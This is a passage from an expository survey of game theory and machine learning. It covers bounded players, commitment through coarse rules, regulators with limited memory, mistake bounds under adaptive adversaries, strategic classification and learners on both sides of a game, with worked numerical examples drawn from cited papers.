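The version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* shows how this works. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while its victim earns 0. Suppose the limited player uses this three-state machine.

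| State | Machine plays | If the opponent cooperates, go to | If the opponent defects, go to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | Cooperate | Greedy | Punishing |
| Greedy | Defect | Friendly | Greedy |
| Punishing | Defect | Greedy | Punishing |

An opponent who always cooperates alternates between earning 3 and 0, for an average of 1.5 a round. Defecting when the machine is in its friendly state earns 4, but the opponent then earns 0 for two rounds before the machine returns to that state, for an average of 1.33. Constant defection earns 1. The opponent's best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, and the machine averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The opponent could hold the machine to 1 a round by always defecting, but this would lower the opponent's own average by 0.5, and the machine's strategy would never change.

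A limited player can blackmail its opponent only in a game where both sides have something to lose. Gilboa and Samet show that in zero-sum games, the unlimited player can drive the machine's long-run average payoff down to the amount the machine can guarantee itself. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails, an opponent who has worked out how a deterministic machine plays can win every round from then on.

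A limited player is much safer if its opponent is limited too. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) studies repeated zero-sum games in which both sides choose automata to play for them. As the machines grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, even if one machine has, for example, the square of the other's number of states. When both machines are large, even a gap of that size therefore makes almost no difference to the average payoff.

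### A buyer with a low cut-off

Cho and Libgober cite Gilboa and Samet in making a similar point about single-threshold classifiers. Suppose a lot is worth 10 on good days and 4 on poor ones, as in the first section, but now costs the seller 2. A rational buyer would pay about 7, leaving the seller the whole gain of 5. If the buyer's algorithm buys only at 2.50 or below, the seller's best price is 2.50. The seller then earns 0.50 a day and the buyer gains 4.50.

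A rational buyer cannot get this price, because the seller knows it would also accept 6. The buyer with the low cut-off benefits because it would turn down offers worth taking, though it never has to, since the seller has no reason to make one. The buyer's and seller's choices therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

The result holds only if the seller's gain from a sale is the same in every state. Suppose instead that a lot costs the seller 2 on poor days, when it is worth 4 to the buyer, and 8 on good days, when it is worth 10. With a cut-off of 2.50, the seller sells only on poor days, the buyer pays 2.50, and the buyer's average gain falls to 0.75 a day. Raising the cut-off to 8.50 would restore trade on good days, but the seller would then charge 8.50 on poor days too, and the buyer would lose an average of 1.50 a day.

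A player may also benefit from being insensitive to small differences in its own payoffs. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* studies the strategic benefits of grouping payoffs together. For instance, a buyer who saw no difference between gaining 1 and gaining nothing could refuse a price of 6 without regret, and would not need an algorithm to commit it to refusing.

### Coarse rules when data is scarce

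Simple rules can also help when no opponent is trying to exploit them. In *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, Al-Najjar and Pai (2014) model decision makers who could use finely tuned rules but choose coarse ones to avoid overfitting.

Suppose a buyer sees ten slightly different prices close to 6.50, and at each price the lot is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4. Buying is then always the right choice and gains about 0.50 on average. The buyer has five past cases at each price. Under a fine rule, which uses only the five cases at the current price, the buyer buys only if at least three of those lots were worth 10. This happens half the time, so the average gain is 0.25. Under a coarse rule, which pools all fifty cases, the buyer buys about 90 per cent of the time and gains 0.45 on average. With 200 cases at each price, the fine rule would lead to the right choice 99 per cent of the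 time, and the buyer could also use it to detect a price at which the lots really were worse.

In this account, the amount of data determines how coarse the rule should be. Al-Najjar and Pai add that a decision maker may choose a coarser rule when the stakes are higher. One plausible reason is that higher stakes call for more confidence, and with a fixed amount of data, the decision maker gets it by pooling more cases. But the argument assumes that no one manipulates the data. When a seller sets the prices, pooling them can be dangerous, as it was for the buyers who treated 19.6 and 19.9 as the same price.

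Coarse beliefs can also destroy cooperation between learners who are equally limited. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) considers an endless line of players, each of whom can cooperate at a cost θ, between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the next player cooperates. Cooperation can last only if players expect it to make the next player more likely to cooperate. Each player's beliefs come from a model that sorts situations into groups and minimises its squared prediction error plus a penalty *c* for every group. When nearly everyone cooperates, defection is so rare that the model puts it in the same group as cooperation and predicts the same behaviour after both, so players see no reason to cooperate. If there is a single possible cost, a cooperation rate *f* can last only if *f*(1 − *f*)θ² ≥ *c*. With *c* = 0.01, cooperation can't exceed about 96 per cent when θ = 0.5, and can't last at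 all when θ is below 0.2. Spiegler proves that when there are several possible costs, no equilibrium has cooperation at *m* or more of those costs if 2*cm*³ > 1. With *c* = 0.001, players can cooperate at no more than seven of the costs. Without the penalty, full cooperation is an equilibrium at every cost.

### A regulator with a small memory

Liu and Miao (2025), in *Asymmetric Rationality*, study a learner that can choose how to use its limited memory. In one of their examples, a regulator judges a drug on evidence from the company that makes it. The regulator wants to approve the drug only if it works. The company knows whether it works and wants approval either way. The company cannot fake or hide a trial result, but it decides after each trial whether to run another, and trials cost it nothing. When the company stops, the regulator has to decide whether to approve the drug.

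The regulator has *m* memory states, and its current state is all it remembers of past results. Before the trials start, it commits to a protocol that specifies how each result changes its memory state and what it will decide in each state if the company stops. The company knows the protocol and can see the current memory state. For the calculations below, suppose half of all drugs work and each trial gives the right verdict 70 per cent of the time.

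Liu and Miao begin with a natural-looking protocol that has three memory states. The regulator starts in state 2 and moves up one state after a good result and down one after a bad result. If the company stops, the regulator rejects the drug in state 1, tosses a coin in state 2 and approves in state 3. Once the regulator reaches state 3, it stays there regardless of later results.

The company can always get approval by running trials until the regulator reaches state 3. A bad result only moves the regulator down to state 1, from which two good results in a row lead to approval. Approval takes about two trials on average for a drug that works and about eleven for a useless one. The regulator therefore approves every drug and is right half of the time, as it would be without any evidence. Making approval less likely in state 3 doesn't help, because the company would still run trials until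 the regulator reached that state, and good drugs would be approved less often along with bad ones.

### Why the best protocols for neutral evidence fail

Protocols with no final states do no better than this one, in which only approval is final. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out in 1970 how to learn with a limited memory when the evidence comes from a neutral source and never stops. With three states, the regulator should again move up after good results and down after bad ones, but in states 1 and 3 it should ignore most results that point the other way. It then spends nearly all its time in those two states. For a useless drug, it is in state 1 about 5.4 times as often as in state 3. If someone with no stake in the matter asked for a decision at a distant date, the regulator would be right 84.5 per cent of the time.

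The company, however, chooses the date. Because the regulator never stops learning, a run of good results can always return it to state 3, even if the drug is useless. The company waits for that to happen and then stops, so it doesn't help that the regulator's memory is in the right state most of the time. Liu and Miao point out that such protocols are fully manipulable, and the company gets approval with certainty.

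### Two final states and what they cost

The regulator can protect itself by making both approval and rejection final. In Liu and Miao's repaired three-state protocol, a good trial result in state 2 leads to final approval and a bad one to final rejection. The regulator also rejects the drug if the company stops before running a trial. A company with a useless drug therefore still runs the trial, because a 30 per cent chance of approval is better than none, but a second trial can't change the decision. The regulator is right 70 per cent of the time, and Liu and Miao prove that no other protocol with three memory states does better.

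They also prove that, with any number of memory states, the regulator can restrict itself to protocols of this kind, which have two final states and reject the drug if the company stops in any other state. This is partly because a company that can move freely among several memory states will wait for its favourite and stop there, so the regulator loses nothing by making that state final. If this leaves three final states, the regulator can remove the middle one by choosing at random between the other two, with odds that give the same chance of approval.

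With more memory, the regulator can base its decision on more than one trial. Suppose that it has five states, starts in the middle one, and decides when it reaches state 1 or 5. If it moves one state after every result, it decides once good results outnumber bad ones by two, or the reverse. This takes 3.4 trials on average, and the regulator is right 84.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose that when a result calls for a move into state 1 or 5, the regulator makes that move only one time in ten. Accuracy rises to 91.5 per cent, and the average number of trials rises to 23. If it makes the move one time in a hundred, it is right 92.6 per cent of the time, after about 215 trials on average. Accuracy can approach 92.7 per cent but never reach it. Liu and Miao's model does not penalize these delays.

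This table compares the best accuracy, or the limit that the regulator can approach, with the two kinds of evidence.

| Memory states | Evidence from a neutral source | Company decides when to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 92.7% |

Each figure in the last column equals the neutral figure in the row above. Liu and Miao prove that this holds in general, so protection against the company takes exactly one memory state.

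The reason is how much evidence a chain of memory states can hold. Each state has a ratio of how often the regulator visits it when the drug works to how often the regulator visits it when the drug is useless. From one state to the next, this ratio can grow by a factor of at most γ, which measures how far apart the best and worst trial results are as evidence. Here γ is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. With neutral evidence, a chain of *m* states has *m* − 1 steps, so the ratios at its two ends can differ by a factor of γ^(*m*−1).

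Against the company, two of the regulator's *m* states have to be final, one for approval and one for rejection. The *m* − 3 steps between the other *m* − 2 states contribute a factor of γ each. The last trial contributes one more, because the regulator enters final approval only after a good result and final rejection only after a bad one. The total is γ^(*m*−2), which is what *m* − 1 states achieve with neutral evidence.

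The loss shrinks as memory grows, from 20 percentage points with two memory states to 4 points with five. If the regulator starts with a strong opinion, a small memory may be useless. When only one drug in ten works, a regulator with three states can do no better than rejecting every drug, which is right 90 per cent of the time. A fourth state raises this to 92.1 per cent.

A regulator's ability to commit can matter more than its memory. Suppose that 40 per cent of drugs work, and that a regulator remembers every result but cannot commit to a rule in advance. When the company stops testing, the regulator approves any drug that is more likely than not to work. The company therefore runs trials until good results outnumber bad ones by one, and then stops. Every drug that works eventually reaches that point, but so do 43 per cent of the useless ones, and the regulator is right 74 per cent of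 the time. A regulator with four memory states and a binding protocol can be right close to 85 per cent of the time. Perfect memory with commitment would be better still, since accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of memory states grows. The four-state regulator's small memory is therefore a modest handicap, and its commitment protects it.

### Copying whoever does better

A player may be hard to beat even if it follows a very simple rule and does no planning. In *Unbeatable imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) study a player who copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. They consider games in which both players have the same actions and payoffs, and ask how far ahead of the imitator an opponent can get over unlimited time if it knows the rule and never makes a mistake. This test differs from exploitation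 because it compares the two players' earnings with each other rather than with the Stackelberg value.

Suppose two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. The imitator starts at 4. If the opponent produces 6, the price is 2, and the opponent earns 12 to the imitator's 8. In the next round both produce 6, so the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. The opponent is 4 ahead and can never increase its lead. If it had instead produced 5 and then 6, it would have gained 3 in the first round and 1 in the second, for the same total lead of 4.

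An opponent who cares about its own profit does best to produce 4 as well, instead of trying to get ahead. Both firms then earn 16 a round. A more sophisticated learner, which works out the best reply to the opponent's past output, does worse. The opponent can produce 6 every time until the learner settles on 3, and then earns 18 a round to the learner's 9. The opponent doesn't exploit the learner in the sense used so far, because 18 is the Stackelberg value, but its lead grows by 9 every round.

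In *Once Beaten, Never Again* (2012), Duersch and colleagues prove that if the game is an "exact potential game", an opponent's total lead over the imitator can never exceed the largest possible payoff difference in a single round. In the games they study, this condition means that the difference between the two players' payoffs is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the first player's action and one that depends only on the second's. The opponent therefore gains no more from several small steps than from one large one, as in the example. Exact potential games include every symmetric game with two actions, as well as standard models of public goods and of price competition between firms with differentiated products.

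The rule fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent plays paper and wins. The imitator then copies paper, the opponent plays scissors, and the opponent keeps winning every round. Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can build up an unlimited lead only in games that, like this one, have a set of actions each of which loses to another action in the set. As they explain in their 2010 working paper, when there are finitely many actions, an opponent who keeps winning must eventually return to one it has already used, and the actions in between form such a set.

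Small changes to the rule can also remove the protection. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last action whether or not it did better. *Once Beaten, Never Again* gives a three-action game in which an opponent can lead tit-for-tat around a cycle, losing by 1 in two of the three rounds and winning by 10 in the other. The imitator is safe there because it never leaves the action that beats the other two. An imitator that also copies after ties can be exploited too. Suppose two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. This imitator could follow the opponent from a price equal to cost, where neither firm earns anything, up to a high one. The opponent could then undercut it step by step until the price was back at cost, and start again.

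### When the protection fails

A fixed rule can influence only an opponent who knows about it. A seller who has not heard of the buyer's 2.50 cut-off may go on charging 7 and sell nothing. The seller can find a single cut-off by trying lower prices, but more complicated rules can take much longer to discover. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects until the opponent has played a particular sequence of moves. A machine with 21 states can require a sequence of 20 moves, and whatever strategy the opponent uses, there is some 20-move sequence that the opponent won't play in the first million moves.

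Experimenting can also hurt the opponent. Some machines punish the opponent forever for a single early move, and an opponent who doesn't know which move triggers the punishment can't safely find out. Fortnow and Whang call such strategies "vengeful". Gilboa and Samet exclude them by requiring that every state of the machine be reachable from every other. Without that requirement, the stronger player may have no dominant strategy, and the weaker one can't rely on a particular reply.

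The opponent must also believe that the rule will last. If the seller charges 6 every day, lots at that price are worth 7 on average, and an algorithm that refits its cut-off to the record will start to buy. The price can then rise towards 7, and the buyer loses its advantage. The regulator also has a reason to change its rule after a final rejection, because another free trial would still give it information. If the company expects the regulator to look at one more result, the rejection isn't final, and the company can keep trying until it gets approval. Liu and Miao assume that the regulator can't change its protocol, and note that private changes would raise difficult questions about whether a player with imperfect memory can stick to a plan.

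Both sides can make commitments. If the seller has also committed never to sell below 6, it never trades with the buyer with the 2.50 cut-off, and together they give up a gain of 5 a day.

Even a known and credible rule has to suit the game. Suppose the buyer's algorithm meets equal numbers of sellers whose costs are 2 and sellers whose costs are 5. A cut-off of 2.50 gains 4.50 from each seller in the first group and nothing from the others, or 2.25 on average, which is better than the 1.50 that a cut-off of 5.50 gains from every seller. If the second group's costs are 3 instead, a cut-off of 3.50 is better because it gains 3.50 from every seller. A designer who knows neither the costs nor the values can't tell which cut-off to commit to. Cho and Libgober observe that the wider the range of markets an algorithm has to serve, the more classifiers its designer will want to include. But an algorithm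 that chooses among classifiers by fitting its data is no longer committed to any of them, and the seller can again set the trap with the rare price of 15.

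## When a learner's predictions can be relied on in a game

A designer who lets an algorithm fit its data gives up the protection of a fixed rule and depends on the algorithm's predictions. The positions described so far first disagree about when those predictions are reliable and whether a richer class of rules would make them reliable. The answers depend largely on what the counterpart can do. The guarantees described earlier for fitting a single rule and for boosting hold only if the counterpart commits to one policy. They do not cover a counterpart who picks each case after studying the learner's record, alters its own features, or is also learning.

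### An opponent who picks every price

Suppose a seller sets both the price and the quality of each lot, and so decides whether the lot is worth buying. The seller always leaves at least one cut-off price that would have given the right answer at every price so far. The buyer's algorithm has to find such a cut-off, which is guaranteed to exist between 0 and 10.

The seller first charges 5. If the algorithm buys, the seller delivers a bad lot, which means the cut-off is below 5. If the algorithm rejects, the lot was good, which means the cut-off is 5 or more. Either way, the algorithm has made a mistake, and the cut-off could still be anywhere in the remaining half of the range. The seller then charges the middle of that half, 2.50 or 7.50, and does the same again. After 20 rounds, the algorithm has made 20 mistakes. The remaining interval is only about a thousandth of a cent wide, but it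 still has a middle, so the seller can continue forever.

Single cut-offs in one direction have a VC dimension of 1 and are easy to learn from independent draws. After *t* independent prices, the chance that the next one falls between the highest price known to be good and the lowest known to be bad is at most 2/(*t* + 1), so mistakes soon become rare. But the seller in the example puts every price in that gap. Randomising doesn't help the algorithm, because the seller can decide the quality of each lot by tossing a coin, which makes any guess wrong half of the time.

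The measure that matters against such an opponent is the Littlestone dimension, which goes back to work by Nick Littlestone in 1988. The seller's plan is a tree, with the first price at the root and a branch for each answer leading to the next price. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) uses the same picture, a binary search tree, for cut-offs. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every possible sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, also give it as a recursion for classes where it is finite:

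$$L(H) = 1 + \max_{x}\min_{y} L(H_{x,y}), \qquad L(\emptyset) = -1.$$

Here *H_{x,y}* is the set of rules in *H* that give the answer *y* in case *x*. The opponent looks for a case in which the learner could still make many more mistakes whichever answer is correct. The learner's best defence is to give the answer *y* for which *H_{x,y}* has the larger Littlestone dimension. Each time that answer is wrong, the dimension of the remaining set of rules falls by at least one, so the learner can make at most *L(H)* mistakes in all.

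If the seller can use only whole cents from 0.01 to 10.00, there are 1,000 prices and 1,001 possible cut-offs. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining cut-offs eliminates at least half of them with every mistake, so it can't make more mistakes than log₂ of the number of cut-offs. The exact maximum is that logarithm rounded down (Daga and Ramu, 2026, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*), which is nine here and 19 with a million prices. This limit applies only if the seller is actually restricted to those prices. If only the learner rounds prices to a grid, it has the same weakness as the buyers who treated 19.6 and 19.9 as one price.

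Extra capacity makes this problem worse. To avoid a trap like the price of 15, a buyer needs rules for rejecting one band of prices and buying at all others. By Daga and Ramu's formulas, an opponent can force 18 mistakes on a learner with such rules when there are 1,000 prices, and 33 if the rules may reject two bands. The obvious way to find a band is to wait for the first price inside it and then search for each end separately. Daga and Ramu show that for about half of all price lists with fewer than 100,000 prices, an opponent can force one more mistake on a learner using this method than on the best learner.

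These limits assume that some rule in the class is always right. If none is, the learner can at best do about as well as the best rule in hindsight. Hanneke and colleagues give a randomised method whose total regret over *T* rounds is at most of the order of √(*LT* log(*T*/*L*)), where *L* is the Littlestone dimension. A richer class may contain a better rule, but the learner takes longer to do about as well as that rule. Low regret also doesn't rule out exploitation, as the three-action game showed.

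The number of mistakes also depends on how the learner may combine its rules. Suppose that exactly one price is a bargain, and that every rule in the class has the form "buy at this price and no other". A learner that must use one of these rules always has a price at which it would buy, so the opponent can name that price and deliver a bad lot. If the list of prices is infinite, the opponent can do this forever. A learner that takes a majority vote among three different rules of this kind never buys, because no price gets more than one vote. Its only mistake is to decline the bargain the first time it is offered, after which it knows which price is the bargain. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any class with a finite Littlestone dimension, majority votes among a limited number of its rules can keep mistakes within a constant factor of the minimum. Voting can't reduce the number of mistakes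 below the Littlestone dimension, so it doesn't help with cut-offs on a continuous line.

According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), researchers usually read Littlestone's result as bad news because even very simple classes have an infinite dimension. The paper gives this as the main reason to study opponents without complete control. A real seller is usually such an opponent, since it wants profit and may not be able to change the quality of a lot after seeing what the algorithm will do.

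### Whether the game has a value

The same condition determines whether some games have a value. A zero-sum game has a value if, by randomising, one player can guarantee itself a certain average payoff and the other can keep it from exceeding that payoff, at least approximately. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game has a value when both players have finitely many actions. If they have infinitely many, the game may not have one. Suppose two players each write down a whole number and the larger one wins. Whatever mixture of numbers one player uses, the other can reply with a number so large that it almost certainly wins. Whoever has to commit to a mixture first will therefore almost certainly lose, so the game has no value.

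If the rows and columns of this game are in order, the winning entries form a triangle. Cut-offs and prices form the same triangle, since a cut-off leads to a purchase at every price up to it. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a win-or-lose game with a finite VC dimension and all the smaller games inside it have values exactly when the game contains no infinite triangle. A finite Littlestone dimension rules out infinite triangles, because an opponent could force nine mistakes on the 1,000 cut-offs in a triangle with 1,000 rows, and more on larger triangles.

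Even then, an optimal strategy may not exist. If one player picks a whole number and the other tries to guess it, the first can choose at random from 1 to *N* and lose with a probability of only 1/*N*, but no strategy reduces that probability to zero. This difficulty doesn't arise in a market with prices in whole cents and a maximum price, because the game is finite, but it matters for learners with a continuum of offers to consider. Other work has extended these minimax results. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) drops the assumption of a finite VC dimension. *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (2021) proves a similar theorem for real-valued payoffs, and *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) gives methods for computing approximate equilibria when each player can find its best replies.

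### Applicants who change their features

In the next setting, the learner trains on honest data, and people change their features once the rule is public. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model. A "Jury" publishes a classifier. A "Contestant" with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*, and does so if acceptance is worth more than that cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. In the paper's motivating example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and applicants' parents respond by filling their attics with unread books.

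Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, that a book costs 2, and that admission is worth 100 to every family. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, families with 51 to 99 books will buy enough to get in. If it publishes a cut-off of 149, a family with 100 books will spend 98 on another 49, but a family with 99 won't buy any because it would have to spend 100, as much as admission is worth. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, though some of their families have to buy books they don't need.

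This works because the cost of a change depends only on the costs of the starting and final states. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable. If *g(x)* is the cost of having features *x*, then moving from *x* to *y* costs *g(y)* − *g(x)*, or nothing if *g(y)* is lower. Everyone who needs to move will choose the accepted state with the lowest *g*. A person therefore gets in if their *g(x)* is high enough to bring that state within reach, so every rule the school might publish has the same effect as a single cut-off on *g*. This makes learning easier, and Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes close to the best achievable accuracy even when the underlying pattern is computationally hard to learn. For general costs, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard.

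### Boundaries that no published rule can produce

*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies costs that are not separable. Each person's features are a point in space, and the cost of changing them is the distance moved. Acceptance is worth α, so nobody moves further than that, and everyone within α of the accepted region gets in. The "effective" classifier, which describes who gets in according to their original features, is therefore the published one with its accepted region expanded by α in every direction. If the boundary is a straight line, it shifts by α, and the learner can correct for this as the school did.

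A curved boundary changes shape. If the accepted region is a disc of radius *r*, the effective region has radius *r* + α. Curvature is one divided by the radius, so a boundary with curvature κ acquires the curvature

$$\kappa_\Delta = \frac{\kappa}{1+\alpha\kappa}.$$

Curvature is positive where the accepted region bulges outwards and negative where the rejected region does. Suppose α is 1. An accepted disc with a published radius of 0.5 has a curvature of 2, but its effective radius is 1.5, so its effective curvature is 2/3. However sharply the published boundary bulges outwards, the effective curvature can't exceed 1/α. A rejected disc of radius 3 inside an accepted area shrinks to radius 2, and one of radius 0.9 disappears because everyone in it can reach the edge.

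Some boundaries are therefore impossible. If the deserving applicants are exactly those inside a disc of radius 0.8, the school can't admit only them, because even a rule that accepts a single point admits everyone within a distance of 1. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also rule out accepted regions that are narrow strips, that bulge outward with a curvature above 1/α, or that have outward corners where straight edges meet, since those corners always come out rounded.

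A universal approximator is a class of rules, such as sufficiently large neural networks, that can approximate any boundary as closely as desired. The impossible boundaries show that such a class loses this property once people can move. A larger network allows a more intricate rule, but people can still move across the boundary.

The loss can be severe. Suppose applicants are on a line, and every deserving one has an undeserving neighbour just to the left and another just to the right. A rule based on their original features would classify everyone correctly. But wherever a deserving applicant can move to be admitted, at least one of these neighbours can move too, so every correct admission comes with a wrong one. The best possible rule rejects everyone and is right two-thirds of the time. If deserving and undeserving applicants alternate along the line, spaced 1 apart, accuracy is at most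 0.5 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is at most 70 per cent when α is 2 and about 55 per cent when α is 10.

### Why VC dimension can rise or fall

Movement can reduce the capacity of a class because it erases detail. In one of Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's examples, it reduces the VC dimension from infinity to zero. Each rule accepts everyone except the people inside some collection of small, separate discs, and the class contains a rule for every possible collection. The class can therefore label the centres of the discs in any way. If each disc has a radius below α, everyone inside can move out, so every rule ends up accepting everybody. The learner's results on new cases will then match its results on the sample very closely, but only because the learner no longer distinguishes between people.

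Movement can also increase the VC dimension. Suppose each rule in a class accepts one small disc, or a ball in higher dimensions, and no two of these overlap. No two points can then receive all four patterns of labels, so the VC dimension is 1. Movement expands the regions so that they overlap, and if they are suitably placed, the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of features. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that movement can't lower the VC dimension if it is finite to begin with and the class remains the same when all the features are rescaled, as it does for polynomials and most neural networks. They conjecture that a learnable class always stays learnable.

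They ran experiments to measure how much people's movements reduce accuracy. They drew 25 points for each of two groups from overlapping bell-shaped distributions in the plane, repeated this 20 times for every setting, and calculated an upper limit on the accuracy any rule could achieve when α was 0.5, 1 or 2. Without movement, an unrestricted rule classifies every point correctly. With movement, the best accuracy fell further below 100 per cent the more the groups overlapped and the further people could move. When the groups overlapped heavily, it was still well above the accuracy of the best straight line, so flexible rules kept part of their advantage. However, the 100 per cent baseline comes from a rule that can memorise the sample, so the gap measures the loss in what rules can express and may not match the loss of accuracy on new cases.

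In another experiment, the original boundaries were random polynomials of degree 1 to 10, and the complexity of each effective boundary was measured by the degree of the simplest polynomial that described it. A small α made little difference to the degree. A larger α usually raised it, because parts of the boundary ran into each other and left sharp kinks. But a very large α removed much of the detail from the most complicated boundaries.

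A learner can become more accurate by anticipating how people will respond to it, without any change in capacity. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, trained small neural networks on nine public datasets and simulated how people would alter their features. Using the simulation method that worked better on most datasets, they found that 5 to 29 per cent of cases could change their classification when the networks had standard training on unaltered data. Networks of the same size that took the response into account during training were more accurate on seven of the nine datasets. Accuracy rose from 80.75 to 85.50 per cent on data about bank customers and from 61.20 to 64.19 per cent on one credit dataset. On one of the other two datasets, it fell slightly, from 78.84 to 78.21 per cent. These results are for simulated people who know the network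 and respond according to the paper's model of their behaviour.

### When features change and the opponent adapts

An opponent is harder to handle when it can both pick the next applicant and rely on that applicant to alter features. Suppose there are ten certificates. Anyone without a certificate can get any of them, and anyone with one can hide it. A lender knows that some rule of the form "accept holders of certificate *k*" would classify everyone correctly, but doesn't know *k*.

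If the lender takes a majority vote among the ten rules, it accepts no one, because nine of them vote against each certificate. When a reliable applicant without a certificate arrives, the lender wrongly rejects her. It learns nothing from this mistake, because under any of the ten rules she would have got the right certificate and been accepted. The same mistake can happen every day. If the lender accepts some certificates instead, the opponent sends an unreliable applicant who already holds one of them, and this mistake eliminates only that certificate. Accepting people without a certificate doesn't help, because unreliable applicants can hide theirs. The opponent can force nine mistakes, whereas the learner needed only one in the similar problem with one bargain price, where nobody could alter anything.

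*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) proves that if each applicant has up to Δ possible changes to choose from, an opponent can force at least Δ − 1 mistakes on any learner that doesn't randomise, even when the class of rules is small. The paper also gives an algorithm whose number of mistakes is at most on the order of Δ times the logarithm of the number of rules. Randomising helps if the lender draws a rule and applicants see it before they respond, because regret per round then shrinks to zero. If applicants respond knowing only the probability of each rule, regret per round may not shrink.

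*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) gives further evidence against secrecy as a defence against gaming. In its model, applicants who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the mistakes of a learner that doesn't randomise by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), or by the number of different people who could end up looking the same. Applicants who guess the rule wrong change their features without benefiting, and the learner then records those misleading features.

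### Learners on both sides

A counterpart that is fitting a model isn't trying to mislead anyone, but its behaviour may still be hard to predict. In *Cross-Validation Equilibrium*, Spiegler and Waizmann (2026) study players who each delegate their predictions to an algorithm and then choose the best action given the prediction. The algorithm has a noisy measurement of the other player's average behaviour in each situation. It can keep the situations separate or group some together and use the group's average. Grouping hides real differences but averages out noise. The algorithm chooses the grouping with the smallest expected squared error on fresh data, which is the idea behind cross-validation. In equilibrium, the algorithms measure the same behaviour that their predictions produce.

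Unlike the model in Spiegler's *Machine-Learning to Trust*, this model has no penalty for each additional group, so coarse models win only when they predict better.

In the main example, two players know whether the state is good or bad, and the two states are equally likely. A player who cooperates in the bad state always loses 1. In the good state, a player who cooperates gains 1/3 if the other does too and loses 1 otherwise, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates at least three-quarters of the time. Rational players can cooperate every time in the good state. Now suppose each measurement is too high or too low by *d*, with equal probability, and *d* is greater than 1/2. The table shows an equilibrium for *d* = 0.6, in which the true rate of cooperation is 1/4 in the good state and zero in the bad one.

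| Error in the bad state | Error in the good state | Better model | Predicted cooperation in the good state | Player's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | Separate states | −0.35 | Defect |
| −0.6 | +0.6 | One group | 0.125 | Defect |
| +0.6 | −0.6 | One group | 0.125 | Defect |
| +0.6 | +0.6 | Separate states | 0.85 | Cooperate |

When the errors have opposite signs, grouping the states cancels them out, and the pooled prediction is far more accurate than two separate ones but too low to support cooperation. When the errors have the same sign, grouping can't cancel them, so the algorithm keeps the states apart. The player cooperates only when both errors are positive. This happens a quarter of the time, which is the rate the algorithms were measuring. In the good state, each player loses an average of 1/6, which is worse than never cooperating, while rational players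 who cooperated would gain 1/3.

The noise in the example is so large that it leads to predicted cooperation rates below zero. If *d* is 1/4 or less, full cooperation survives, because the algorithm separates the states and even its lowest estimate is at least 3/4. To keep the analysis simple, Spiegler and Waizmann also let the algorithm compare groupings on unlimited fresh data without using that data to improve its estimates. This assumption probably makes the estimates look worse than a careful user would accept.

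They prove that as the noise vanishes, players in any limit of these equilibria have correct average beliefs within the finest grouping their algorithm can use. If that grouping separates all the situations a player can face, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. A learner without the capacity to separate two situations will keep treating them alike however much data it has. With enough capacity and little enough noise, predictions become reliable even though both sides are learning.

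### How much noise is little enough

The answer depends on the game. In Spiegler and Waizmann's team-effort game, two colleagues see a state θ, which takes one of two values with equal probability, and choose efforts *a_i* and *a_j*. Each receives

$$\delta\theta(a_i+a_j) + (1-\delta)a_i a_j - \tfrac12 a_i^2 .$$

When δ is small, the colleagues care mainly about matching each other. In the Nash equilibrium, both set effort equal to θ. But if each expects the other to work equally hard in both states, neither has much reason to respond to the state. The difference between states is then so small that even slight noise hides it, and the algorithm does best to ignore the state. For any fixed amount of noise, effort approaches the average of the two values of θ as δ approaches zero.

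With little noise, each colleague then earns about (θ₁ + θ₂)²/8. Spiegler and Waizmann compare this with a Nash payoff of (θ₁ + θ₂)²/4, which is twice as large. But their own formula for the Nash payoff gives (θ₁² + θ₂²)/4 in this limit, so each colleague earns half the Nash payoff if one of the values is zero, but four-fifths of it if the values are 1 and 3. The order of the limits also matters, because for a given δ, reducing the noise far enough restores the Nash result.

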